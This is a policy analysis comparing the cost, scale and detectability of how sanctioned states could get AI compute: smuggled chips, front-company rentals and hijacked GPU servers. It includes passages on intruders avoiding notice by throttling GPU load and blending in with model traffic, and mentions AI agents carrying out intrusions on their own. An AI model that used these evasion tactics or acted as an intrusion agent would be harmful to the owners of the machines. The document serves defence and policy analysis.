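Training normally stops when one machine disappears, and then restarts from the last saved copy. Suppose the engineers save every ten minutes and need another ten to restart. Losing a machine then wastes 15 minutes on average. With 1,000 machines that last a month each, the job loses about a third of its time. If they last only a week, it makes almost no progress. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16 times as many GPUs, but a faulty GPU or GPU memory interrupted it only about once every six hours.

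The table assumes that machines disappear one at a time, but an owner who discovers an intruder may shut down the whole cluster, cutting off the intruder's access to any copies saved on it. For a 70-billion-weight model, the saved state of a pretraining run takes up nearly a terabyte, because training stores several numbers for every weight. Copying that to a safe place takes more than two hours at 1 gigabit a second, and the owner may notice so much data leaving.

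Hijackers also have to accept whatever hardware they find. Some of the ShadowRay attackers' software initially accepted machines with only four processors, and later required eight. Such machines are good enough for mining, but in a training job that divides the work equally, every chip waits for the slowest. An H100 paired with an A100 would be idle about two thirds of the time. Slow links between sites would add further delay.

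Other criminals can also force an intruder off a hijacked computer. Lumelsky and Elbaz found several groups competing for the same Ray clusters, shutting down each other's miners and sometimes the owners' jobs. One group's software stopped nearly any other program that used more than a quarter of a processor's capacity, so a training job would be an obvious target.

Fine-tuning is much less exposed to these problems. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model on 100 million tokens would take about 19 hours on eight A100s, limited to 60 per cent of their capacity to avoid notice. Oligo saw one connection stay open for longer than that, at 22 hours. If the engineers train only a small set of additional weights, a common way to save memory, they can copy out the resulting file in minutes.

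Inference is easier still, because a user can send the next request to a different server if one fails. If ten Ollama servers each had 87 per cent uptime and failed independently, all ten would be available at once only a quarter of the time, but at least one, which is all the user needs, would almost always be available.

### How owners notice

An unusually high bill is the clearest warning that a cloud account has been hijacked. Victims have faced fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). In 2024 Sysdig calculated that stolen model access could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day. A company with spending alerts could spot such charges within hours, while one that waits for the monthly invoice might take weeks. An earlier sign, according to Brucato and Clark, is the use of a model that nobody in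 the company normally uses.

An organisation that owns its machines gets no such bill, but it pays for the electricity. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts when busy and perhaps 100 when idle. An intruder who puts eight idle GPUs to work adds about 5 kilowatts, which a large data centre could easily miss. A thousand would add around 600 kilowatts, which the operator would probably investigate.

If the GPUs are already busy, hijacking them adds little to power use but slows the owner's jobs. The ShadowRay attackers often used only about 60 per cent of a cluster's capacity to make this less obvious, though Oligo also found machines running at almost full load. In one case, Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity while a hidden miner was using 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory.

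Owners may also assume the extra use is legitimate. Hultquist warns that intruders can hide more easily when a company has just installed AI systems, because it expects its use of computing power to jump. The owner of an unprotected Ollama server may not be monitoring it at all. Clark notes that the owner would see a busy machine and an open connection, but not the attack the model was being used for.

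The risk of discovery rises quickly with the number of victims. Suppose each victim has a 1 per cent chance of noticing on any given day. With one victim, the chance of discovery reaches 50 per cent after about ten weeks. With 100 victims, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one notices on the first day. The intruder loses little if the owner wipes the machine, but if the owner calls in a security firm, the firm may expose the servers that control all the other hijacked machines.

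The ShadowRay attackers survived that kind of exposure because miners can open new accounts and carry on. A state would have more to lose, since investigators could learn what it was working on and identify its other operations from there. It would therefore be much safer for a state to hijack a few GPUs in one poorly monitored laboratory than a few in each of a hundred such laboratories.

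## What would the same three jobs cost by each route?

A sanctioned state pays roughly $3.50 to $5 for an hour of H100 time, whether it smuggles the chip or rents it. An hour on a hijacked server can cost far more or far less, depending mainly on how long the intruder keeps the server. These prices matter for running and fine-tuning models, but much less for pretraining, because no known intruder has held enough GPUs to pretrain a model and because a state can download a finished one instead.

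### The formula

One formula covers all three sources of compute:

cost per useful GPU-hour = (set-up cost + running cost + chance of being caught × what is then lost) ÷ (GPUs × hours held × share of time in use × efficiency)

Set-up cost is what the state spends before any work starts, such as the price of a chip or the time of the hackers who break into a server. Running cost covers rent and electricity. The risk term is the average loss, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $100,000 adds $10,000.

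The formula's denominator measures the work the state gets. A useful GPU-hour is the 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP that an H100 does in an hour of a well-run training job, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. A GPU that sits idle half the time provides half as many useful hours. Efficiency is 1 when the GPUs share a server or a fast network, and it falls towards 0 as slow links make it harder for them to work together.

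### The price of a GPU-hour

A smuggled H100 costs about $50,000 in China. If it lasts three years and is busy 70 per cent of the time, it works for about 18,400 hours, which comes to $2.72 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* puts the total power draw at 1.37 kilowatts per chip, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity raises the cost to $2.91 an hour.

That is almost exactly the open-market rent, which was $2.95 an hour for an H100 on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The rent moves a lot. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported $3.28 in early September, up 22 per cent in a month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that customers were paying $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Inside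 China, an index that converts several kinds of GPU to H100s stood at 16.5 yuan, or about $2.35, according to Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026).

A sanctioned state pays more than these prices because of middlemen, lost shipments and closed accounts. The table applies the formula to one server with eight H100s.

| Term | Smuggled | Rented through a front company | Hijacked |
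|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $400,000 (reported prices) | included in the markup (assumed) | $17,000 (assumed) |
| Running cost | $28,800 (assumed power price) | $25,500 (assumed 50% markup) | $0 |
| Chance of being caught × loss | $100,000 (assumed) | $1,300 (assumed) | $10,000 (assumed) |
| Hours held | 26,280 (assumed) | 720 (assumed) | 336 (median for all intrusions) |
| Share of time in use | 70% (assumed) | 100% (assumed) | 60% (as in ShadowRay 2.0) |
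| Efficiency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Cost per useful GPU-hour** | **$3.59** | **$4.65** | **$16.74** |

For smuggling, the table assumes that one shipment in five is lost to seizure or fraud. For renting, it assumes that the state books 30 days at a time and that one booking in ten ends early, with half the money lost.

The hijacking figures are the least certain. They depend on the assumptions that one hacker needs a week to find and enter a suitable server, and that one in ten discoveries of a hijacked server exposes tools and other servers worth $100,000. The hacker's week is worth $17,000 if the hacker would otherwise have stolen the 2026 weekly average per North Korean hacker.

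The 336 hours are 14 days, the median time that intruders spent in a network before being discovered, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). That figure covers every kind of intrusion, and few of them involve GPUs. An owner might notice heavy GPU use sooner than quiet spying. But Mandiant also found that espionage groups aimed for "extreme persistence", so a state's hackers might go undetected for much longer than 14 days.

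For comparison, Arizona State University Research Computing's *Rates and Services Pricing Card* lists a server with four H100s at $154,200, or about $38,500 per GPU. At that price, a lawful owner would pay $2.29 per useful hour. On these assumptions, being barred from buying chips legally adds about $1.30 an hour to the cost of owning one, and lost shipments account for slightly more than half of that.

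### Assumptions that change the ranking

Smuggling comes out cheapest in the table, but a single different assumption can put either of the others ahead.

| Changed assumption | New cost per useful GPU-hour | Cheapest source |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled server busy 40% of the time | $6.29 | renting |
| Smuggled chips at the Iranian price of $90,000 | $6.31 | renting |
| Chips at the $34,000 Russia paid in India, with none lost | $2.04 | smuggling |
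| Rented with no markup | $3.10 | renting |
| Hijacked server held for 120 days | $1.95 | hijacking |
| Hacker's week worth $1,000, with no risk of exposure | $0.62 | hijacking |
| Hijacked server has A100s instead of H100s | $50 | smuggling |

Whether smuggling or renting is cheaper depends mainly on how much the chips are used. A smuggled server costs less than a rented one only if it is in use more than about 54 per cent of the time. The price of electricity hardly matters, since even at 30 cents a kilowatt-hour, smuggling would cost less than renting through a front company.

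Whether hijacking is cheaper than renting depends on how long the hackers keep access to a server and how much they could earn doing something else. At the assumed costs, a hijacked server becomes cheaper than a rented one after about seven weeks. North Korea's hackers are unusually expensive to use this way because they could otherwise be stealing so much money. A state whose hackers would otherwise earn nothing would break even in about 19 days, or almost immediately if it did not mind being exposed.

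### Cost of the three jobs

Multiplying the hourly costs by the size of each job gives these totals:

| Job | Smuggled | Rented through a front company | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on 16 GPUs for a year | $350,000 | $650,000 | $1.4 million |
| Fine-tuning with 10^22 FLOP (7,000 GPU-hours) | $25,000 | $32,000 | $116,000 |
| Fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP (70,000 GPU-hours) | $250,000 | $320,000 | $1.2 million |
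| Pretraining with 10^25 FLOP (7 million GPU-hours) | $25 million | $32 million | over $300 million, in theory |

The training figures for smuggling assume that the state has other work for the chips before and after the job. The theoretical figure for hijacked pretraining also allows for slow links between sites.

### Running a model for a team of operators

Sixteen H100s are enough to run a model with a trillion weights. If the service has to be available day and night, smuggled servers cost about half as much as rented ones. But a team that needs the model only 40 hours a week could rent sixteen GPUs for about $155,000 a year, less than half the cost of owning them.

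The hijacked service would need two servers at a time and would have to replace each one every two weeks, which means about 52 successful break-ins a year. The operators would also have to set up the model again after each replacement, unless they kept a spare server running.

Any dedicated server is poor value for a small team. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that a $350,000 server with eight H100s can serve DeepSeek-R1 to 16 people at once, at $21 per million output tokens. The paper promotes a rival chip, so it may overstate the cost of GPUs. Ornn, a company that tracks GPU prices, estimates in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that running open models on fully used rented GPUs costs only $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens. The models and methods differ, but much of the gap comes from the number of users. A GPU can answer many people almost as quickly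 as one, so a large service spreads the cost of the same chip over far more answers.

That is why an account on someone else's service is usually cheaper. Subscriptions for thirty operators at $200 a month each would cost $72,000 a year. At the largest discount reported on the black market, 97 per cent, they would cost about $2,200. Any dedicated server would cost far more, but with subscriptions the operators' questions would pass through a foreign company's computers.

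### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning jobs vary widely in size. The earlier example of a 30 GPU-hour job on a model with 70 billion weights would cost $140 through a front company. A job of 10^22 FLOP would train the same model on 24 billion tokens. A job of 10^23 FLOP would train it on 240 billion tokens, which is enough to improve its overall ability in a language.

Real projects give similar figures. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a 70-billion-weight model that its developers trained on a further 200 billion tokens, mainly to improve its performance in Southeast Asian languages. The rule of thumb gives 58,000 GPU-hours for that training. The developers used about 76,000, including some later training on example conversations.

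The same list includes a model with nine billion weights, which its developers trained on about 200 billion tokens using eight H100s. That job takes roughly 10^22 FLOP. The list gives 1,350 GPU-hours, which is impossible because the chips would have had to exceed their maximum speed. The developers probably ran all eight chips for 1,350 hours, or 56 days. At the efficiency assumed here, the job would take 36 days.

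Renting suits this kind of work because the state can stop paying when the job ends. If it bought a smuggled server for a single 10^22 job and then left it idle, each useful hour would cost about $72. An intruder using 60 per cent of a hijacked server would need 60 days for the job, or four or five servers in a row if it kept each one for 14 days.

Reinforcement learning can take considerably more computing. The Chinese company MiniMax used 512 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for three weeks to teach its M1 model to reason. The run took about 258,000 GPU-hours and cost $530,000 in rent. At this section's prices, a front company would pay about $1.2 million for the same number of GPU-hours, and an intruder would need 160 hijacked servers.

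### Pretraining in one place

A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 3,200 H100s three months. Renting them costs about $32 million, including the middleman's markup. Buying them on the black market costs $160 million upfront, or $200 million if one shipment in five disappears, but the state can use the chips for years. The $115 million Iran has earmarked would cover the rent but not the purchase. A run ten times larger, 10^26 FLOP, would cost about $320 million to rent or $1.6 billion to buy before losses.

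The black market has offered enough chips for the smaller run. In late 2024, CNAS found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Server listings that mentioned stock offered about 1,200 GPUs each on average, so three typical sellers could have supplied the cluster if their claims were true. CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

Large orders also attract attention. Epoch AI notes that the 2,400-chip order arranged by the broker known as William was big enough that Nvidia staff had to inspect the equipment to check that it had been properly installed.

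These estimates assume a competent team. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. The run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula gives 2.3 million hours for that much computation, so even one of the world's most efficient laboratories needed about a fifth more. Apertus, a public Swiss model with 70 billion weights and about 15 trillion training tokens, took around 6 million GPU-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, compared with 4.4 million by the formula. A Russian laboratory should therefore budget at least 20 to 40 per cent more than the figures here, and a team new to large training runs probably needs much more. None of these figures includes failed experiments.

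### Training across scattered sites

A state that cannot assemble 3,200 GPUs in one building might spread them over many small sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, modelled how well this would work for a developer trying to hide a training run from regulators. In the model, each site has at most the computing power of 16 H100s, and an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second.

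In normal training, the chips exchange results after every step. Rahman assumes that each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, then sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The sites average the changes and continue from the result. Rahman measures the efficiency of this method with a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.37 means that 100 GPU-hours at scattered sites achieve the same as 37 GPU-hours in a single cluster.

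The factor is the product of three smaller ones:

efficiency = delay factor × compression factor × divergence factor

The delay factor reflects how far the copies drift apart between exchanges, a loss of 2 to 10 per cent. Compressing the summaries 150-fold loses about 1 per cent. Most of the loss comes from divergence, because each site learns from different text and the average of many different changes is worse than a single well-informed one. The divergence factor falls from 0.90 to 0.15 as the number of sites grows. In the largest runs, neighbouring sites can share one bigger model, which reduces the number of copies but adds a small loss.

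| Training compute | Sites | Hardware at each site | Efficiency factor | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 16 H100s | 0.80 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200s | 0.37 | $30.7 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | 50 A100s | 0.15 | $441 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100s | 0.39 | $3.8 billion |

At 10^25 FLOP, scattering the hardware costs about three times as much as putting it in one place. Increasing the compute tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, multiplies the cost by 124.

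The extra money also buys less effective compute than the raw figures suggest. Each site's memory limits the size of the model, so the largest runs train a small model on far more text than is efficient for its size. After correcting for this, Rahman finds that the 10^26 run is equivalent to a well-designed run of 2.1 × 10^25 in one cluster, and the 10^25 run to one of 6.4 × 10^24. A developer who chose the larger run would therefore pay 124 times as much for just over three times the effective compute.

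Slower internet also raises the hardware cost. The hardware for 10^25 FLOP costs $12.9 million with a connection of 1 gigabit a second, and $2.8 billion with 10 megabits a second. Rahman thinks limiting internet speed is an impractical defence, because anyone who can buy hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of GPUs can pay for a good connection.

The model allows up to two years for a run, a limit Rahman chose for a world in which a treaty has slowed AI progress. At today's pace, the limit would be about four and a half months, because anyone planning a longer run could do better by starting later with improved chips and methods. Meeting the shorter limit would take more than five times as many chips, though a sanctioned state that only wants an AI model of its own may not mind finishing late.

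The estimates for the largest runs are the least certain, because Rahman fitted the model to experiments with no more than 16 sites and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to thousands of sites.

### Why hijacked machines would do worse

The developer in Rahman's model owns the hardware, knows what is at each site and can leave it running for two years. Rahman also assumes that all sites finish each round of work at the same time, but argues that ordinary breakdowns would not change the conclusions, noting that Meta had one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours when it trained its largest Llama 3 model.

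If an intruder keeps a 16-GPU site for 14 days, it provides 5,400 GPU-hours. At that rate, the intruder would lose sites about nine times as often per GPU-hour as Meta had failures. Meta could usually restart or replace the faulty part, whereas an evicted intruder has to find a new victim.

With an efficiency factor of 0.37, a hijacked eight-GPU server held for 14 days contributes about 600 useful hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need around 11,600 such servers in total, at a cost of about $314 million. This estimate is optimistic, because finishing in two years would require holding about 220 servers, or roughly 1,760 GPUs, at any one time, and Rahman's efficiency factor is already down to 0.26 with 101 sites. The largest ShadowRay 2.0 clusters had at most about 130 A100s each.

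A replacement server also has to download the current model before it can help, which takes about seven hours for 160 billion weights at 100 megabits a second. That is a small loss for a server that lasts two weeks but a large one for a server that lasts a day.

Newer training methods can tolerate some of this. They continue once most sites have sent results, add late results to the next round, and use different kinds of chip together. But they cannot help if one investigation exposes the whole network, or if a security company publishes a fix and hundreds of owners install it in the same week.

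*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which willing participants, who could join and leave freely, trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet. Each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200 chips, and an average of 16.9 participants contributed to each round. Their machines computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged results for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. The finished model was broadly comparable to Meta's Llama 2 from 2023.

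The run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of 10^25. An average of 24.4 participants were submitting work at any time, but the system used only 16.9 of them, partly so that the others could quickly replace anyone who left. Those spare machines reduce efficiency in the formula by another 30 per cent. When participation fell, Lidin and colleagues had to lengthen the training schedule. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, and the project paid them, which gave them a reason to stay.

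*Agora* (2026) describes a training run that looks more like a network of hijacked computers. Over 40 days, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. That took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, as much as 19 H100s would do in constant use over the same period. Renting that much computing power would have cost about $53,000. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be nearly 400 times larger.

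### When a finished model replaces pretraining

A state that downloads open weights doesn't have to pretrain a model. Reproducing DeepSeek-V3 at the front-company price would cost about $13 million even if nothing went wrong, but its weights are free, as are those of newer, much stronger models.

Stealing a closed model could also be cheaper than training one. RAND puts the budget for a routine operation by a leading state hacking service at up to $10 million. If each attempt cost the full $10 million and only one in ten succeeded, each stolen model would cost about $100 million, which is less than a third of the cost of renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Renting chips to train a smaller model of 10^25 FLOP would cost less than $100 million.

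A state that already has a trained model's weights only has to pay for running and fine-tuning it. It could rent sixteen GPUs for a year and do a fine-tuning job of 10^23 FLOP for under $1 million in total. Pretraining still makes sense for Russia, which wants its own companies to know how to do it, and for any state that fears the supply of open models will end.

### The routes compared

Besides cost, the routes differ in when their risks arise. Smugglers can operate for years before anyone charges them. In one case described in *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, prosecutors say the exports continued from October 2022 to July 2025. Renters face a problem sooner, because ordinary customers are already competing for the same chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a rush for GPUs earlier in 2026 that raised H100 rents by 40 per cent. With that much demand, a provider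 could easily turn away a new front company with no history.

| Route | Cost | Scale | Detectability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | about $3.60 per GPU-hour, mostly paid in advance | a few servers to thousands of GPUs | often months or years after delivery | high once running, but with no official support |
| Rented servers | about $4.65 per GPU-hour through a front company | a few GPUs easily, thousands with difficulty | the provider sees the size of the job but may not know the customer | low to medium, since an account can close within minutes |
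| Open weights | free, plus the compute to run them | models about three months behind the best closed ones | almost none for a private download | permanent, but future releases may stop |
| Stolen weights | up to about $10 million per attempt | one leading model at a time | unknown, with no confirmed theft | permanent, but without updates |
| Copying by distillation | about $50,000 for a million answers, plus training | part of the original's ability | low for a thousand answers, high for millions | permanent once trained |
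| Hijacked compute | about $17 per GPU-hour if held for two weeks, $2 if held for four months | a few GPUs, far too few for pretraining | typically days to months | low |

Smuggled chips suit Russia best because its laboratories have enough work to keep them in use. Renting suits Iran's occasional large jobs because chips cost so much there. Open weights suit all three states, especially North Korea and Iran, which are unlikely to be able to pretrain a strong model. Stolen weights would be most useful to Russia, which has capable hackers and engineers who could run the model. Small-scale distillation would suit Iran, which has skilled researchers but few chips. Hijacked computers suit North Korea's hackers, but only for small jobs whose loss would do little harm.

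## When would hijacked compute be the preferred route?

Skilled intruders can usually steal more valuable things than computing power. Renting a thousand H100s for a month would cost about $2.1 million at the open-market rate of late November 2026, or $3.3 million through a front company. The Bybit theft alone brought North Korea $1.4 billion, enough to rent them through a front company for 35 years. A state that can steal on that scale can pay for compute, and its hackers would have less time to rob exchanges if they spent months hijacking GPUs.

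Other states' hackers also have other uses for the networks they break into. American agencies said in August 2024 that an Iranian group with government ties was selling access to hacked networks to ransomware gangs, probably without the government's approval. A hacker who can sell access to a whole network has little reason to settle for its spare GPU time.

This argument is weaker for ordinary hackers than for the best ones. The $17,000 a week used in the previous section for a North Korean hacker's time is the average for 2026, but the Binance theft accounted for $6.36 billion of the $7.4 billion stolen that year. Without it, the average falls to about $2,400 a week. At that rate, a server with eight H100s hijacked for two weeks costs $7.70 per useful GPU-hour instead of nearly $17, and most of that cost is the $10,000 assumed for the risk of exposure. The hijacked server becomes cheaper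 than a rented one after about 23 days instead of seven weeks.

### When money does not help

Money is of little use to a sanctioned state if nobody will sell to it. Sellers have turned away large, suspicious server orders, and a front company with no history competes with ordinary customers for scarce GPUs. Nvidia now also requires neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out, to list their customers before it allocates any chips (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*).

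However, refusal is mainly a problem for large buyers. A state that wants sixteen GPUs can try dozens of sellers in China until one agrees. It may fail to buy 3,000, but it could not hijack that many either.

Some access also costs nothing extra, because the hackers already have it for another reason.

### Spies who are already inside

An intruder who has already broken into a network to spy on it can also use its GPUs without a second break-in. The clearest example is a suspected Chinese group that Google found running AI on its victims' machines.

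The extra activity puts the spying at risk. Using eight H100s at 60 per cent of capacity for two weeks saves the spy about $7,500 that it would otherwise pay to rent similar servers through a front company. If that use raises the chance of discovery by ten percentage points, it makes sense only if the access is worth less than $75,000, and access to a ministry or a weapons laboratory is usually worth far more.

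A spy therefore has a better reason to use the victim's GPUs when they make the spying less likely to be detected. Copying out a terabyte of files to search elsewhere may trigger an alarm. A model running inside the network can pick out the few hundred files that matter, so the spy needs to copy only those. If the victim already runs a model for its staff, the intruder's requests may look like an employee's. The search takes hours of GPU time rather than weeks, and it is probably the most realistic case in which a well-funded state would choose hijacked compute.

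### Short jobs in independent pieces

Hijacked machines suit work that can be split into separate requests, such as translating messages or searching stolen documents, because losing one server barely disrupts it. Clark points out that hijackers also face no usage limit or bill when they use an unprotected model server.

But such jobs are cheap by any route. Suppose a spy agency wants to run a million stolen documents of 2,000 tokens each through a model with eight billion weights. That takes about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, or 22 GPU-hours, which the agency could rent through a front company for around $100. It could also run the job on a gaming card for a few weeks without dealing with anyone. Hijacking is the cheapest option for the user only when the servers are already open to anyone who finds them, and even then it saves little.

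### Blaming someone else

A state may prefer hijacked computers when it wants investigators to trace its activity to the wrong country. In October 2019 British and American intelligence agencies said that Turla, a group linked to Russia, had taken over Iranian hackers' servers and used them for its own spying, so victims could easily have blamed Iran.

That helps with the servers that send an attack, because victims can see where the attack came from, but it helps much less with the computer that runs the model. If a North Korean unit writes deceptive emails using a model on a computer in Pyongyang, the recipients never see that computer.

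A state that wants secrecy is safer running an open model on its own hardware, because running it on someone else's machine can reveal more. The hacking tool that Clark describes sent its full instructions to the model with every request. Sysdig, Clark's employer, could observe the server, so it captured the tool's whole design while the developer was still working on it. Some unprotected servers on the internet are decoys that security firms have set up to observe intruders.

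### Using a stolen model where it is

An intruder inside an AI laboratory might run a closed model on the laboratory's own machines, which already have the right chips and software, instead of stealing the weights. Doing so would also get around a limit on outgoing data, one of the better defences against theft of weights. Under the limit from the earlier example, the weights would take years to leave, while a million answers of 2,000 tokens each could leave in five days if the intruder used the whole allowance. An intruder who used only a tenth of it, to avoid crowding out the real users, would need seven weeks.

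In the closest known case, contractors got a key to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which gave them access to the model but not to the machines. A state could gain a great deal from even a few days' use if the model could find software flaws that nobody else had found. But a leading laboratory's clusters are among the most closely watched computers in the world, and once the laboratory removed the intruder, the state would keep only the output it had already collected.

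### No money and no brokers

Hijacking makes the most sense for someone who can neither pay for compute nor find anyone willing to supply it. None of the three states fits this description, because North Korea has money, Iran has experienced smugglers and Russia has both.

Hijacked compute might suit a small unit inside a state better than the state as a whole, since a hacking team does not necessarily have access to the national budget. But Mandiant reported in 2023 that APT43, a group that other firms call Kimsuky, stole enough cryptocurrency to pay for its own infrastructure. A team with almost no money could also run a small open model on a laptop, or buy a stolen $200 subscription for as little as $6. That leaves lone hackers and small criminal groups as the most likely users of hijacked compute. Some of Iran's hackers might also turn to it in wartime if sanctions and bombing cut them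 off from their suppliers.

### Harming the owner

A hostile state might count the victim's loss as a gain. Stolen access to hosted models could do the most financial damage. At Sysdig's worst-case figure of $46,000 a day, two weeks of stolen access would cost the victim $644,000. Hijacking eight H100s for the same period would take less than $8,000 worth of computing time from their owner.

A state that hijacks GPUs probably wants the compute for other purposes, with any harm to the owner as a bonus. If it mainly wanted to do harm, it could delete the owner's files or stop the machines in minutes. It is also hard to harm the owner while using the GPUs quietly, because the more the owner loses, the sooner someone investigates.

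### Would tighter controls push states towards intrusion?

Congress is moving to make smuggling chips and renting servers harder. The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on where advanced chips end up, was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and would also target remote access.

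A House committee passed its version of the Chip Security Act in March. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad. The department could choose between several mechanisms, including on-site audits and location checks. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the audits need only be "periodic", which could give owners time to prepare. The alleged replica servers in the Supermicro case support this objection.

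In one common location check, a computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 100 kilometres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not a chip in the North Korean city of Sinuiju from one in Dandong, just across the river in China. If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, the check shows only that the chip has stopped replying.

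The chip industry disagrees about whether the checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster it could implement them. Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing from Nvidia in writing. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the checks could give hackers a new way into the chips. If so, a measure against smuggling might make hijacking slightly easier.

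On 30 November, Nvidia said it would add its own check by requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It gave no start date.

Under the November 2026 export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to check whether anyone from the arms-embargoed countries or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. India, the source of Russia's largest known delivery, is not among the five. The limit on remote access starts at about 760 H100s, so a front company that rents sixteen is far below it.

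Chip smuggling into China grew after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, and Chinese companies that could not import chips rented them abroad. Russia switched from Western suppliers of simpler components to new routes through third countries. In each case, the buyers moved to another commercial channel.

Individuals have sometimes used stolen accounts instead. In September 2024 Sysdig described a Russian user who had used stolen Amazon credentials to access a Claude model, apparently for a university project. Sysdig suggested that bans on service to countries such as Russia were adding to demand for stolen accounts. In a lawsuit against a defendant in Iran, Microsoft describes a similar trade. These cases involve small-scale use of models that were already trained.

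For larger jobs, prices would have to rise several-fold before hijacking servers for two weeks at a time became the cheaper option. On the previous section's assumptions, a front company would have to pay more than about 5.6 times the market rent, instead of 1.5 times, or the black-market price of a chip would have to rise from $50,000 to more than $240,000. If an intruder can keep a server for four months, no price rise is needed. Whether hijacking is worthwhile therefore depends more on how well owners monitor their machines than on export controls.

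The controls also mainly restrict large quantities of compute, which hijackers cannot supply. If Russia lost its sources of Nvidia servers, its laboratories would probably try Huawei or Chinese cloud companies before attempting to train on hundreds of hacked networks. Some smaller users might turn to hacking, and stricter identity checks could encourage them by making stolen accounts that are already verified and allowed to use GPUs more valuable. Identity rules would therefore work better if providers also made accounts harder to steal.

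### How automated intrusion changes the cost

AI is reducing the labour needed to break into computers. In May 2026 Sysdig documented an attacker whose AI agent started with one software flaw and reached an internal database in four steps. The tool that Clark observed in June left most decisions to the model. Its developer added functions during the first session, and the tool used all of them when it returned two days later. Clark concludes that the cost of running such tools is "collapsing toward zero" for anyone willing to steal compute. That conclusion leaves out the work of building the tool, and the tool was still attacking only practice targets.

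Cheaper labour alone does not make hijacking the cheapest source of compute. Suppose an AI agent could find and enter a suitable GPU server for $1,000, which is what each of GLM 5.3's attacks on Firefox cost. Two weeks on that server would still cost $6.80 per useful GPU-hour with the $10,000 allowance for exposure, or 62 cents without it, compared with $4.65 for renting. Automation therefore helps an intruder who does not care about exposure, such as a criminal who can start again under another name, much more than it helps a spy agency.

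Automation also weakens the argument about hackers' time. A person can't break into a GPU cluster and rob an exchange at the same time, but a state can run a second copy of an agent to do the other job. Hijacked machines could supply the compute those copies need. At $1,000 per break-in, the $7,500 in rent saved by hijacking one server could cover several more attempts, but each additional victim raises the risk of exposure.

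The evidence on defence is mixed. The median time that intruders spent in a network before discovery rose from 10 days in Mandiant's 2024 edition to 14 in its 2026 edition, so better defensive tools have not yet shortened it, though the comparison is rough because the mix of intrusions changes from year to year. But automated tools repeat themselves in ways that people do not, and Clark recommends watching model servers for these regular patterns and unusual volumes of requests. This would help a company that monitors its machines, but the owner of a forgotten server would not see the warning.

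Defenders also have a few months' lead over anyone relying on open models, which helps if they use it to repair their systems. They don't need AI to secure the easiest targets, because putting a password on an unprotected server takes a few minutes.

### What to protect first

Regulators who want to limit the three states' AI should concentrate on bulk supplies of chips and large server rentals, the only known ways for a sanctioned state to get thousands of linked GPUs. Hijacked computers are a poor replacement, so the fear that closing these routes would push states toward hijacking is a weak reason to leave them open.

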